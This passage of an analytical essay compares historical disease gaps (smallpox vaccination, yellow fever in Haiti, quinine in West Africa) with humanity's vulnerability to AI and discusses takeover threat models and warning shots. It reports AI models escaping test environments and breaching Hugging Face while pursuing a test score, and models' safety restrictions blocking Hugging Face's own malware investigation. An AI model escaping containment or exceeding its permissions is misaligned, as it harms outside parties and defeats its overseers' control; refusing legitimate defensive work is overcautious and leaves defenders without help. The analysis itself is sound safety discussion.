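The most useful comparison is among the Assiniboine. Denig estimated that the epidemic reduced them from 1,000 lodges, or households, to 400, and that 200 of those survived because the Hudson's Bay Company had vaccinated them in earlier years. That implies the other 800 lodges fell to 200, a loss of 75%. The two groups shared an ancestry, a language and a way of life, so differences in these cannot explain why one fared better. However, the figures are one trader's round estimates. The vaccinated families had also traded with the British, so some of them may have been farther from the Missouri when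 the disease arrived.

The Sioux offer similar evidence from the American side. The steamboat reached them before it reached the Mandan, and some caught smallpox. But the Sioux do not appear in the official estimate of 17,200 deaths, and Trimble concluded that the 1832 vaccinations had given the bands near Fort Pierre a clear advantage. North Dakota Studies' *Smallpox Among Indian Tribes* describes the peoples south of the Mandan as fairly well protected.

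The vaccinated groups did better in every comparison. Each comparison leaves open some other explanation, but those explanations differ from case to case, so the comparisons are more convincing together than alone. Vaccine probably prevented most of the deaths that the Cree around Fort Pelly would otherwise have suffered. If Martin had been on the steamboat in March 1833, it would probably have saved hundreds of Mandan, even if only half the tribe had accepted it.

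### How the epidemic moved borders

The deaths changed which peoples controlled the northern Plains. The Plains Cree expanded south and west into land the Assiniboine and Blackfoot had held, according to the University of Saskatchewan. The Saulteaux, a western branch of the Ojibwe who also traded at the company's posts, spread into country they had shared with the Cree and Assiniboine. Cree, Assiniboine and Saulteaux survivors often joined together, so much of this change happened without conquest, and the boundaries between the three peoples became less distinct.

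Near the Missouri, the change could be more abrupt. Denig tells of an old Assiniboine chief, The Gauche, who was immune because he had survived smallpox years before. His band had shrunk from 250 lodges to about 60 fighting men. He heard that the Mandan were helpless and set out with 50 men and a peace pipe, planning to enter their village as a friend, kill the survivors and take their horses. But the Arikara had just moved in nearby with about 500 men, and they attacked first, killing about 20 of the Assiniboine.

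The Assiniboine were slow to recover. Denig wrote that they had gained only 100 lodges in the 17 years after the epidemic. At that rate, about 1.3% a year, they would have needed 70 years to return to 1,000 lodges. Their natural growth may have been even slower, because 60 lodges of Assiniboine had moved down from British territory in 1839. The survivors had to give up their hunting grounds south of the Missouri after heavy losses to Blackfoot, Sioux and Crow war parties.

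It is hard to say how much of the Cree expansion was due to vaccination. The Assiniboine had too few horses to compete in the growing bison trade, and would probably have lost territory to their neighbors even without smallpox. But the Cree could hardly have moved into the emptied country so soon if they had lost as many people as the Assiniboine.

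## Did closing the disease gap restore indigenous power?

The Plains Cree gained territory after the epidemic of 1837, but from Indigenous neighbors who had lost more people. Peoples already under colonial rule rarely got back land or self-government when epidemics became milder. By then colonists had settled on their land, taxed their towns and in many places outnumbered them. Medicine could also help the colonizers, especially in West Africa, where Europeans were more vulnerable to disease than local people.

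### Two clocks in central Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521, a year after smallpox reached the region. Disease contributed to the defeat, as did the tens of thousands of Indigenous allies who fought beside the Spaniards. The city fell long before anyone there had a defense against smallpox.

| Event in central Mexico | Year | Years after Cortés landed |
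|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan falls | 1521 | 2 |
| Indigenous population stops shrinking | 1620s–1630s | 101 to 120 |
| Large variolation campaigns | 1797 | 278 |
| Vaccine reaches Mexico City | 1804 | 285 |
| Spanish rule ends | 1821 | 302 |

The Spanish conquered the Aztec capital in two years, and a safe defense against smallpox arrived almost three centuries later. When Balmis vaccinated children in 1804, he protected them from smallpox, but they still lived under a Spanish viceroy.

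Land is the simplest example of why an early loss could last. Suppose a town has 1,000 people who each need one plot. After a century of epidemics, only 100 people are left, and ranchers take over 600 of the 900 empty plots. When the town grows back to 1,000 people, it has only 400 plots, and the ranchers' grandchildren hold titles to the rest. Most of the townspeople must now work for someone else.

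Colonial governments also tended to sustain themselves. Tribute and forced labor supported the officials and soldiers who collected more tribute, and this continued long after the epidemics that had made conquest easier.

Farther north, settlers became so numerous that Indigenous recovery could hardly have changed the balance. The 1830 census counted 12.9 million people in the United States, about two million of them enslaved. Isenberg's figures imply an Indigenous population of about half a million. Even if that population had doubled, the people counted in the census would still have outnumbered it by about 13 to one.

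### Vaccination alongside removal

The Creeks and Choctaws offer a rough test of whether protection from smallpox helped a people keep its land. Doctors vaccinated thousands of eastern Creeks around the time of the Indian Vaccination Act, while thousands of Choctaws were not vaccinated. Both nations lost their homelands. The Choctaws signed a removal treaty in 1830, the Creeks ceded their eastern land in 1832, and the army deported most of the remaining Creeks in 1836.

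Pearson argues that the government used vaccination to make removal possible. That is probably too strong, because the Choctaws' removal went ahead without it. But vaccination could take away a reason to resist, as it did for the Seneca and Shawnee of Lewistown, who had refused to leave unvaccinated. In 1837 the government made medical care a regular part of its removal operations.

Vaccination was a small part of federal policy. The Act's $12,000 was a little over 1% of what the Indian Department drew in 1832. By then, Pearson writes, Native nations had ceded almost 350 million acres, about twice the area of Texas. The government table behind that figure runs to 1838, so some of the land may have been ceded later. The program kept people alive, and Archer may still be right to call it a public health success, but it gave them no way to stay on their land.

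Vaccination also accompanied dispossession on the Plains. In 1858 the government began sending out doctors as special agents for vaccination. One of them, H. T. Ketcham, had vaccinated Arapahos, Cheyennes, Caddos, Apaches and Kiowas around Fort Larned, Kansas, by the spring of 1864. He also reported where people were camping, described them as generally peaceful, and warned that some Kiowas, Comanches and Cheyennes were planning a raid into Texas. According to Pearson, Governor John Evans of Colorado wanted this information to help control the tribes, which he was threatening to destroy. That November, Colorado troops attacked a Cheyenne and Arapaho camp at Sand Creek and killed well over a hundred people, mostly women, children and the elderly.

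Ketcham never reached the Comanches, whose winter camp was about 75 miles south of the fort. Balmis had not reached them either, and they remained independent until 1875. Vaccine usually traveled with colonial officials, so peoples who controlled their own territory were often the last to get it. This makes it hard to find a people that turned medical protection into lasting independence.

The Plains Cree probably came closest. Vaccination helped them stay strong after 1837, and they kept control of much of their country for almost 40 years. In the 1870s, as the bison disappeared and Canadian settlement approached, most of their leaders signed treaties that opened the land to settlers.

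### Growing numbers under colonial rule

In Mexico and Peru, Indigenous people were still the majority when their populations began to grow again. They made up about 60% of Mexico's population in 1810, near the end of Spanish rule, but they did not govern the colony.

Population growth could even weaken a community's bargaining position. As Mexico's population grew, employers had to compete less for workers, and more families had to share the land their communities had managed to keep.

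In Peru, the mita, the forced-labor draft for the mines, continued for decades after the population began to grow. In 1780 José Gabriel Condorcanqui, who called himself Túpac Amaru II, led a huge rebellion in the highlands and demanded an end to the mita. A larger population may have helped him raise an army, but it also left more people competing for land. Many Indigenous troops fought for the Spanish, who executed him in 1781. Spain abolished the mita only in 1812, and independent Peru collected a special tax from Indigenous people until 1854.

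### Yellow fever in Saint-Domingue

In the Caribbean, a different disease, yellow fever, put European armies at a disadvantage. Mosquitoes carry the virus that causes it. The disease is usually mild in small children but can kill adults, and survivors are immune for life. In his lecture *Mosquito Revolutions*, the historian John McNeill (2013) explains that people who grew up in West Africa or the Caribbean had usually caught it in childhood, while soldiers from Europe had not. He thinks inherited resistance probably played no part.

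Sugar plantations made the problem worse. The mosquito that spreads yellow fever lays its eggs in stored water, and plantations had thousands of clay pots that filled with rain between uses. Port cities also stored water in cisterns and barrels for the ships that carried the sugar.

The richest of these sugar colonies was French Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. Hispaniola's original people had almost disappeared from the island, so the side with the disease advantage was mainly enslaved Africans and their descendants. They rose against slavery in 1791, and two years later Britain sent troops to occupy the colony.

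Army returns examined in *Yellow Fever in the 1790s* (Geggus, 1979) show that about 12,700 of the 20,200 British soldiers, or 63%, died in five years. Disease caused about 95% of the deaths. McNeill's figures are higher, at 15,000 deaths among 23,000 soldiers, but the death rate is almost the same.

A lack of immunity does not fully explain such losses. Before the revolution, the colony's garrison had lost an average of 6.25% of its men a year, while the British army usually lost 50% to 75%. Geggus attributes much of the difference to war, which crowded thousands of newcomers into the ports at once. These men also had worse food, camps and medical care than soldiers in peacetime, and they drank more.

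The British survivors did become immune. In August 1795 about 15% of the whole force died. In August 1797 the 67th Foot lost 4% of its men, even though more than a third of them had arrived within the previous nine months. A new general's reforms also helped. By July 1798 the 2,100 remaining soldiers had all adjusted to the local diseases, but most of the army was gone and Britain was already withdrawing the rest.

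Napoleon tried again in 1802, with an army under his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc. *El virus mortífero* (Murgueitio Manrique, 2025) describes how the French landed in February and had defeated the main Black army by the end of March. They then arrested its leader, Toussaint Louverture, and shipped him to France. But yellow fever had broken out in April, and it killed at least 21,000 soldiers and sailors, about half of the new arrivals.

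Other estimates are hard to compare because they cover different forces. Geggus writes that Leclerc's expedition lost almost 25,000 of 35,000 men in nine months. McNeill counts more than 60,000 French troops in all and more than 50,000 deaths from disease. McNeill puts combat deaths at about 1,000, but Geggus calls the expedition's battle losses relatively severe. If Geggus is right, Toussaint's forces did much more than wait for the French to fall ill.

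But they did wait on purpose. Toussaint, who had worked in a hospital, wrote to one of his generals in 1802 that the rainy season would rid them of their enemies. Turner and Sapp (2023) add in *Failure to Plan* that he deliberately confined the French to the ports, where yellow fever was worst.

Disease would probably not have defeated the French without a political crisis. That summer, news arrived that France had restored slavery in Guadeloupe. In response, whole regiments of Black soldiers Leclerc had recruited deserted in August, and the generals Jean-Jacques Dessalines and Henry Christophe later changed sides. Leclerc had depended on these men, who were immune to yellow fever. Haiti declared independence on January 1, 1804, less than four months before the smallpox vaccine reached Mexico City.

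Friends of McNeill have accused him of "mosquito determinism", or crediting insects with a revolution. He replies that people created the conditions for yellow fever by building plantations and ports, and that commanders such as Toussaint chose tactics that exploited the disease. The events of August 1802 support his reply.

The French defeat affected Indigenous peoples elsewhere. According to the National Park Service's *Mosquitoes Contribute to Louisiana Purchase*, the losses helped persuade Napoleon to sell Louisiana to the United States in 1803. The United States paid $15 million for 828,000 square miles. It later deported the Creeks and Choctaws to part of that territory.

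Yellow fever continued to favor people born in the region for another century. Máximo Gómez, who fought Spain in Cuba from 1895 to 1898, said he owed his victory to three invincible generals: June, July and August. McNeill writes that mosquito control and a vaccine then ended the advantage, which had lasted about 250 years.

### Quinine in West Africa

Malaria was the main danger to Europeans in West Africa. African children caught it soon after birth, and many died. Survivors seldom became seriously ill as adults, but they kept this protection only if they continued to be exposed to the parasite. European newcomers first encountered the disease as adults. Philip Curtin's *The White Man's Grave* (1961) estimates that in the late 18th century 30% to 70% of them died in their first year on the coast, and 8% to 12% of the survivors died in each later year.

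*New data on European mortality in West Africa* gives a lower estimate, based on Dutch company records for the Gold Coast, now Ghana. Just under 20% of employees died each year between 1719 and 1760. The two estimates may be compatible, because the Dutch figure mixes newcomers with experienced residents. If a quarter of the employees were newcomers with a 50% death rate and the rest had a 10% rate, the average would be 20%.

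Disease discouraged colonization for decades. A group of 269 British settlers set out for Bulama Island in 1792, and by late the next year all but nine had died or deserted. In 1830 the British government announced that it would withdraw as many Europeans as possible from Sierra Leone and eventually fill their posts with men of African descent, though it never fully did so. In 1841 the government sent an expedition up the Niger River, but called it off after 35% of the Europeans on it died.

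Doctors had been killing some of these patients. They commonly took 20 to 50 ounces of blood at the start of a fever, and could eventually take more than 100 of the roughly 180 ounces in the body, even though malaria already causes anemia. They also gave large doses of a mercury compound that further dehydrated people who were already losing too much fluid. Both treatments became less common on the coast in the 1830s and 1840s.

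Quinine, a drug from the bark of the South American cinchona tree, was the other major change. Doctors had long used the bark against fevers, but in doses too small and irregular to prevent malaria reliably. T. R. H. Thomson, a surgeon on the 1841 expedition, found that six to ten grains of quinine a day worked much better. He took it himself and had no fever in Africa, but got malaria when he stopped taking it in England. In 1854 another expedition took quinine regularly and went farther up the Niger without any deaths.

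The table gives deaths per 1,000 people a year from Curtin.

| Europeans in West Africa | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Navy squadron | 65 (1825–45) | 27 (1858–67) |
| Army enlisted men | 483 (1819–36) | none given |
| Army officers, later colonial officials | 209 (1819–36) | 53 to 76 (1881–97) |

The later officials should be compared with the officers rather than the enlisted men, who were a different kind of group and probably lived in worse conditions. That comparison suggests that deaths fell by about two-thirds to three-quarters. Curtin more cautiously concludes that the reforms of the 1840s cut deaths on shore by at least half.

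Quinine was only one reason for the decline in deaths. The navy's death rate had already fallen from 58 per 1,000 in 1840–42 to 27 in 1846–48, but the navy made quinine its usual preventive only after a report in 1847, though some surgeons used it earlier. The navy had also learned to anchor its ships at least a mile from shore and to send them to a cold climate when yellow fever appeared.

### Did quinine make the conquest of Africa possible?

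Quinine is a poor explanation for the timing of Europe's expansion in Africa, because the large fall in deaths came in the 1840s and most of the continent was still independent 30 years later. Popular accounts often credit quinine anyway. PBS's *How Quinine Caused World War One* says that European powers held about 10% of Africa in 1870 and 90% by 1914, and that quinine "supercharged" this expansion.

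Early on, Curtin more cautiously called the medical reforms a "permissive factor", meaning they allowed conquest without directly causing it. The reforms encouraged missionaries and officials to go farther inland. Britain captured Lagos in 1851 and made it a colony in 1861.

Cohen (1983), in *Malaria and French Imperialism*, raises a stronger objection. The French made surprisingly little use of quinine even into the 20th century, and many of their soldiers died of malaria, but their empire kept growing. They increasingly relied on African troops who had childhood immunity, recruiting them in conquered territories and sending them to conquer others. Leclerc had tried something similar in Saint-Domingue, but in Africa it mostly worked, so childhood immunity did not protect Africans from conquest.

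Cohen argues that conquest lowered French death rates because living conditions and transport improved afterward. In Algeria, the rate dropped from 77 per 1,000 in 1837–47 to 11 in 1892. The drop was larger in Madagascar, where the French force that invaded in 1895 lost 300 men per 1,000 to disease, according to *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)* (2021). France still took the island, and by 1913 the rate among troops stationed there was five per 1,000.

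Curtin's own later book, *Disease and empire*, supports the same conclusion. It shows that death rates among European soldiers in barracks fell by nearly 90% between about 1815 and 1914, while soldiers on campaign in the tropics kept dying of disease at rates as high as ever. In passages that the review quotes, he concludes that the conquest of Africa did more to improve tropical medicine than medicine did to bring about the conquest. He gives more weight to new weapons, which brought easy victories over opponents who lacked them.

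Quinine probably mattered more to the traders, missionaries and officials who lived in Africa all year than to the armies that invaded it. It helped Europeans explore and trade along the rivers before the conquest, and it made colonies easier to run afterward. But France's campaigns show that a government with enough weapons and African recruits could conquer territory while its own soldiers were still dying of malaria.

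### What survival made possible later

People who think recovery mattered politically can reply that a few decades, or even a century, is too short a test. A people that dies out cannot reclaim its land, enforce a treaty or win an election. Many Indigenous societies in Brazil have died out, and no change in Brazilian law can restore their self-government. On this view, vaccination and population growth mattered because they kept peoples alive until political conditions changed.

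In 2020, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that the reservation promised to the Creeks in the 1830s still existed for the purposes of federal criminal law, because Congress had never ended it. The reservation includes most of Tulsa. The ruling limited Oklahoma's power to prosecute Native people there, but it did not return private land. The Creek nation had survived to benefit from the ruling, and some of its legal power now rested on a treaty that had taken away its homeland 188 years earlier.

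Population size mattered more in Bolivia, where Indigenous people remained a large part of the population. The Indigenous population of the Bolivian highlands had stopped shrinking by the mid-18th century, but literacy rules kept most Indigenous people from voting until a revolution about two centuries later, in 1952. Another half century passed before Bolivians elected Evo Morales, an Indigenous Aymara, as president in 2005.

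These cases support the argument that survival was necessary for political revival, but they also show that it was not sufficient. The Creeks also needed a court willing to enforce an old promise, and Indigenous Bolivians needed the right to vote. Nobody can say how much vaccination contributed to either result, since many Creeks and Bolivians would have survived smallpox without it.

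## What does this history imply about how long people would stay vulnerable to AI?

The answer depends partly on how much disease contributed to the conquests. If disease was decisive, peoples who became immune in time might have stayed independent. But immunity alone might not have been enough if the conquerors' other advantages mattered more. Writers on AI have argued about this since 2020.

### Kokotajlo and Barnett on the conquistadors

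In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that an AI system could take over without being enormously superior to people. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, and Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168. They had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubts that these alone were enough. He credits much of their success to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks came from experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, who had taken an emperor hostage, while the Incas knew nothing of the Aztecs' defeat.

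Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, replied that disease was the main cause. When most people in a society are dying, its chain of command collapses, and a small force that is immune can win without being especially clever or well armed. Barnett pointed to Africa, where people had more resistance to Old World diseases and Europeans conquered little before the late 19th century. He thought the main lesson of the conquests for AI was to worry about engineered pandemics.

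Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed most about what happens to a state that loses 90% of its people. Kokotajlo assumed it loses about 90% of its power. Invaders outnumbered 10,000 to one would then be outnumbered 1,000 to one, so their victory would still need another explanation. Barnett thought such a state would lose nearly all its power, because the survivors could no longer organize. Kokotajlo conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he took this back after reading three histories of the conquests.

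The 90% figure is too high for the time of the conquest. That loss built up over a century or more, while a single smallpox epidemic killed perhaps 20% to 50% of a population. In Mexico, Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and his Indigenous allies also caught the disease. Peru fits Barnett's account better, because smallpox came before Pizarro, killed the Inca emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

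Cases outside the Americas support Kokotajlo's argument. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had captured several Indian Ocean ports by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and no help from disease, though he did not try to conquer whole empires. In Africa, France kept gaining territory while its soldiers were dying of malaria. Disease probably made the American conquests much easier, and in Peru it may have been decisive, but Europeans could also conquer without it.

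On Barnett's view, vaccinated Aztecs would probably have kept their independence, and people today could protect themselves from AI by finding the few weaknesses that matter most, starting with biological attack. On Kokotajlo's view, the Aztecs would still have faced opponents with more experience of conquest, even if they had been vaccinated.

That second gap could also narrow. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay offered Japan as a more successful example. Western powers had far better weapons in the 1850s, but Japan modernized its army and economy before anyone conquered it.

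In a later discussion of the conquests, Kokotajlo wrote that what matters is how long people have a realistic chance to drive the invaders out. Once that chance is gone, they have lost, even if the worst harm takes another century to come. The 19-year half-life of epidemic mortality in the Amazon measures how long people kept dying in large numbers. The period in which they could still have kept their independence may have been much shorter.

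### What closing the gap required

The disease gap could close only if enough people survived, the disease changed slowly, and someone found a countermeasure and delivered it to the people at risk. To keep their independence, those people also needed all this to happen in time. AI meets some of these conditions better than smallpox did and others much worse.

Populations began to acquire immunity through people who survived infection, but about three-quarters of Brazil's known Indigenous societies have died out. AI failures so far have left plenty of people able to learn from them. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the system took tens of thousands of automated actions over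 a weekend. Hugging Face later reconstructed much of the attack and published advice for other companies.

Knowledge like this spreads more easily than immunity. Smallpox survivors could not pass their immunity to their children, but a software company can send a fix to all its customers. After a takeover, though, people who had learned the lesson would no longer control the institutions they needed to act on it.

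The second condition, a threat that changes slowly, is harder to meet. Smallpox changed so little that people who had caught it in 1781 were still immune in 1837, and vaccination still worked when health workers wiped out the disease in the 1970s. Developers replace AI systems within months, and a new system may have abilities that existing defenses were not built for. In this respect AI is more like influenza, which can make people vulnerable again with each new strain.

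AI systems can also adapt deliberately. A virus changes through random mutations, some of which happen to spread better, but an AI agent can notice a barrier and look for a way around it. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the agent broke out while pursuing a high score on a cybersecurity test. Defenders can use AI too. Hugging Face used it to detect the attack and work out what had happened.

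Finding a countermeasure may be the hardest part. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?*, the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer cannot trace exactly what went wrong inside it. Instead, they write, the developer retrains the system until the behavior becomes rare.

Jenner did not understand why his vaccine worked, since nobody had discovered viruses, but he could test it by exposing a vaccinated boy to real smallpox. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on an AI system powerful enough to take over, because the system might do so if the defense failed. Developers have to test defenses on weaker systems and hope that the results apply to stronger ones.

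Even tests on weaker AI systems can hurt outsiders, much as some variolated children in Chiapas infected their neighbors. Doctors could limit that risk by isolating patients or variolating a whole town at once. AI developers can isolate a system under test, but nobody can make the rest of the world immune to it beforehand.

Even a good countermeasure helps only the people who can get it. When Hugging Face began investigating the attack, it asked leading AI models for help, but their safety restrictions blocked the work because it involved malicious software. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes the company's advice to other defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack. William Todd's success in 1837 likewise depended on having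 vaccine in stock before smallpox arrived. But a model that will analyze malicious software for anyone may also help attackers improve it, whereas nobody could use cowpox to start a smallpox epidemic.

The last condition is time. The smallpox vaccine came almost three centuries too late for the Aztec state. Nobody knows how long people would have between the first AI systems that could seriously threaten them and the first that could defeat them. Even a few years might make a large difference. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), thinks takeover would look about three times less likely if researchers had three years to work with AI of roughly human ability, though this is only one person's judgment.

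### A gap that keeps reopening

A simple model shows why quick defenses may not be enough. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of real AI risk.

Let G be the gap between the harm AI systems could do and the harm people could prevent, and set it at 1 to begin with. Defenses close the gap at a rate d, and new systems add an amount g each year:

change in G per year = g − d × G

The gap stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at G = g/d. Before that, its size after t years is

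G = g/d + (1 − g/d) × e^(−d × t)

If defenses alone would halve the gap every six months, d is 0.693 ÷ 0.5, or 1.39 per year. The rate can be greater than 1 because it applies continuously to whatever gap remains. If new systems add nothing, the gap halves six times in three years, falling to 1/64 of its original size. If new systems add 0.5 a year, the gap settles at 0.5 ÷ 1.39, or 0.36, instead of closing.

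Suppose also that the yearly risk of takeover is proportional to the gap, and is 10% when the gap is 1. The last column of the table gives the total risk over 30 years.

| Time for defenses to halve the gap | Added each year (g) | Gap after 1 year | Gap after 3 years | Where it settles | Risk of takeover in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 | 7% |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 68% |
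| 6 months | 2 | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 99% |
| 19 years | 0 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0 | 84% |

The last row uses the half-life from the Amazon. Its gap eventually disappears, but so slowly that takeover is still likely before then. In the second row, the gap shrinks by almost half in the first year, but progress nearly stops by the third, and the remaining risk of 3.6% a year accumulates. After the first year, people might reasonably expect the gap to be gone soon.

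The second row also assumes that new systems always add the same amount. If g starts at 0.5 and doubles every year, the gap shrinks by a third in the first eleven months, returns to its original size after two years and is almost twice as large after three. Early success would then be weak evidence of how the gap will change in the long run.

Births had a similar effect in the history of smallpox, because each year more children were born without protection. Occasionally a new disease also arrived, such as cholera in the 1830s, and the smallpox vaccine gave no protection against it.

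The model leaves out a lot. It treats vulnerability as one number, although a society could be well defended against hacking and still be helpless against a biological attack. It also treats g and d as independent, but a new AI system could increase the danger and improve defenses at the same time, so a high g might come with a high d. The most serious omission is the possibility of a sudden jump, since the model only lets the gap change gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a jump and think people would not recover from it.

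### Would a smaller disaster teach people in time?

A warning shot is a limited AI disaster or near miss that could prompt people to act before a worse one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A system that could defeat humanity would have no reason to make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster that people survived would probably come from a much weaker system.

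Their argument depends on a distinction between before and after an AI system becomes powerful enough to kill its developers. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes this distinction from the book's supplement. Developers have to align the system, meaning give it goals compatible with human wishes, before that point, and the alignment must still hold afterward, in conditions nobody has been able to test.

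In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares this to launching a space probe. NASA's Mars Observer flew for 330 days, then lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA was experienced with rockets, but once the probe was in space, nobody could reach it to repair the valve.

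The usual objection is that people can learn from weaker systems. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book, quotes the reviewer Clara Collier, who argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people will have more than one chance. Each system would be only a little stronger than the last, so its failures would help people prepare for the next.

A commenter on the same essay replies that the book's case requires that we can learn almost nothing about future superintelligence from today's methods. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky and Soares go too far in arguing that current methods must fail, rather than that they might. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, also criticize the book for offering too little evidence for its conclusion.

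Surviving smallpox protected people from catching it again, but not from measles. Similarly, earlier AI failures will help people prepare for a superintelligent system that fails in much the same ways, but people may be unprepared for one that can do things earlier systems could not. Nobody can be sure in advance which kind of system developers will build, but the more they change between one system and the next, the less they should rely on earlier tests.

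According to *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, people might also avoid the single decisive test by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI system could take over. This is harder if many systems might cooperate against people. The conquistadors are a discouraging precedent because they won without being united. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fell into civil war during the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo infers that AI systems might likewise defeat humanity while competing fiercely with each other.

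Even if a useful warning came, people might not act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo program. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers identified the probable cause, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. COVID-19 is their example of a wasted warning. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but governments did not respond to the possibility by banning research that makes viruses more dangerous. As of August 2025, such research was continuing worldwide, largely without restrictions.

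They also fear that people would learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed more powerful AI to defend itself. But they admit that a small disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one. They cite the Iraq war as a precedent, because some US officials had wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and used the attacks to justify it, although Iraq had little to do with them.

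The Hugging Face breach is a small test of these predictions. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, it would not be news. This escape made headlines, and because it harmed an outside company, nobody could dismiss it as a contrived laboratory result. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), a partly machine-written database entry, reports that models from Meta and Anthropic had also escaped test environments and that the state of Alabama opened an investigation. The reaction was stronger than the collective indifference they had described. But an investigation is far from the ban they want, and a breach in which nobody died cannot show how governments would respond to a disaster.

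The smallpox epidemics on the Plains support part of each side's case. Earlier outbreaks had persuaded the Hudson's Bay Company and Congress to support vaccination, which saved lives in 1837. But officials in the American program had turned down a doctor who offered to travel beyond the Mandan villages, so the people farthest upriver remained unprotected.

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which is closer to quarantine than to vaccination. Strict quarantine worked very well against influenza in American Samoa in 1918, but looser quarantines in Fiji and Tahiti failed. American Samoa had one governor who could enforce the rules on every arriving ship. Nobody has such authority over the world's AI developers, so governments would have to agree on a halt and enforce it.

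### Does the danger ever pass?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period that could end. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Such a catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction or a permanent collapse or dystopia, and an AI takeover could cause one. Ord hopes that people can eventually reach what he calls existential security, when the risk is low and stays low.

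A low risk is not enough if it never falls further. *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's calculation that at a constant 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe, because the risks would add up to only about 10% over an unlimited number of centuries. In the earlier model, the gap therefore has to keep shrinking toward zero rather than settle at 0.36 or even a much lower level.

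One reason to hope that people would not stay vulnerable forever is that humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. The number of diseases that crossed the Atlantic was also limited, and new ones came less often once most had arrived. But cholera took more than 300 years to arrive, and influenza and COVID-19 show that new diseases never stopped appearing completely. Even if the number of dangerous technologies is limited, there could still be too many for people to withstand.

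The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall. In *High risk, low reward*, he calls the idea that risk is high now but will soon drop the "time of perils" hypothesis. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value because humanity's future could be so long. If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected value of the future is only (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.2, or four centuries' worth of human life. So if the risk is high now, it must soon fall very far for the future to have astronomical value.

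Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. That value depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe the world becomes afterward.

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of surviving it | Value if later risk is 1% per century | Value if later risk is 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 1.6 centuries of human life | 16 centuries |
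| 10 centuries | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 50 centuries | about 1 in 70,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, surviving this one makes little difference, because humanity will almost certainly die out in a later one. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending a great deal on surviving makes sense if the danger lasts only a weekend, but if it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

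Thorstad then examines the reasons people give for expecting the danger to be short-lived. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that Ord says little about how this would happen, and that unity could not help enough. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country's government has now. Thorstad allows for a factor of up to 20, but even that is much smaller than the change in priorities he thinks is necessary.

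Another argument, from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising at first and then falling as countries grow rich. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for the hypothesis, but he objects that the original model treats consumption as the source of risk, while most people who worry about existential risk worry about technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one toward it, and that governments tend to spend too little on safety when other countries share the benefits.

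The newer *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) deals with technology directly. It points out that stopping progress is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. Further development can reduce the risk by producing solutions and by making society rich enough to pay for them. The growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high. But the argument about wealth still relies on a planner who chooses how much to spend on safety, so it does not answer Thorstad's worry that real governments will spend too little.

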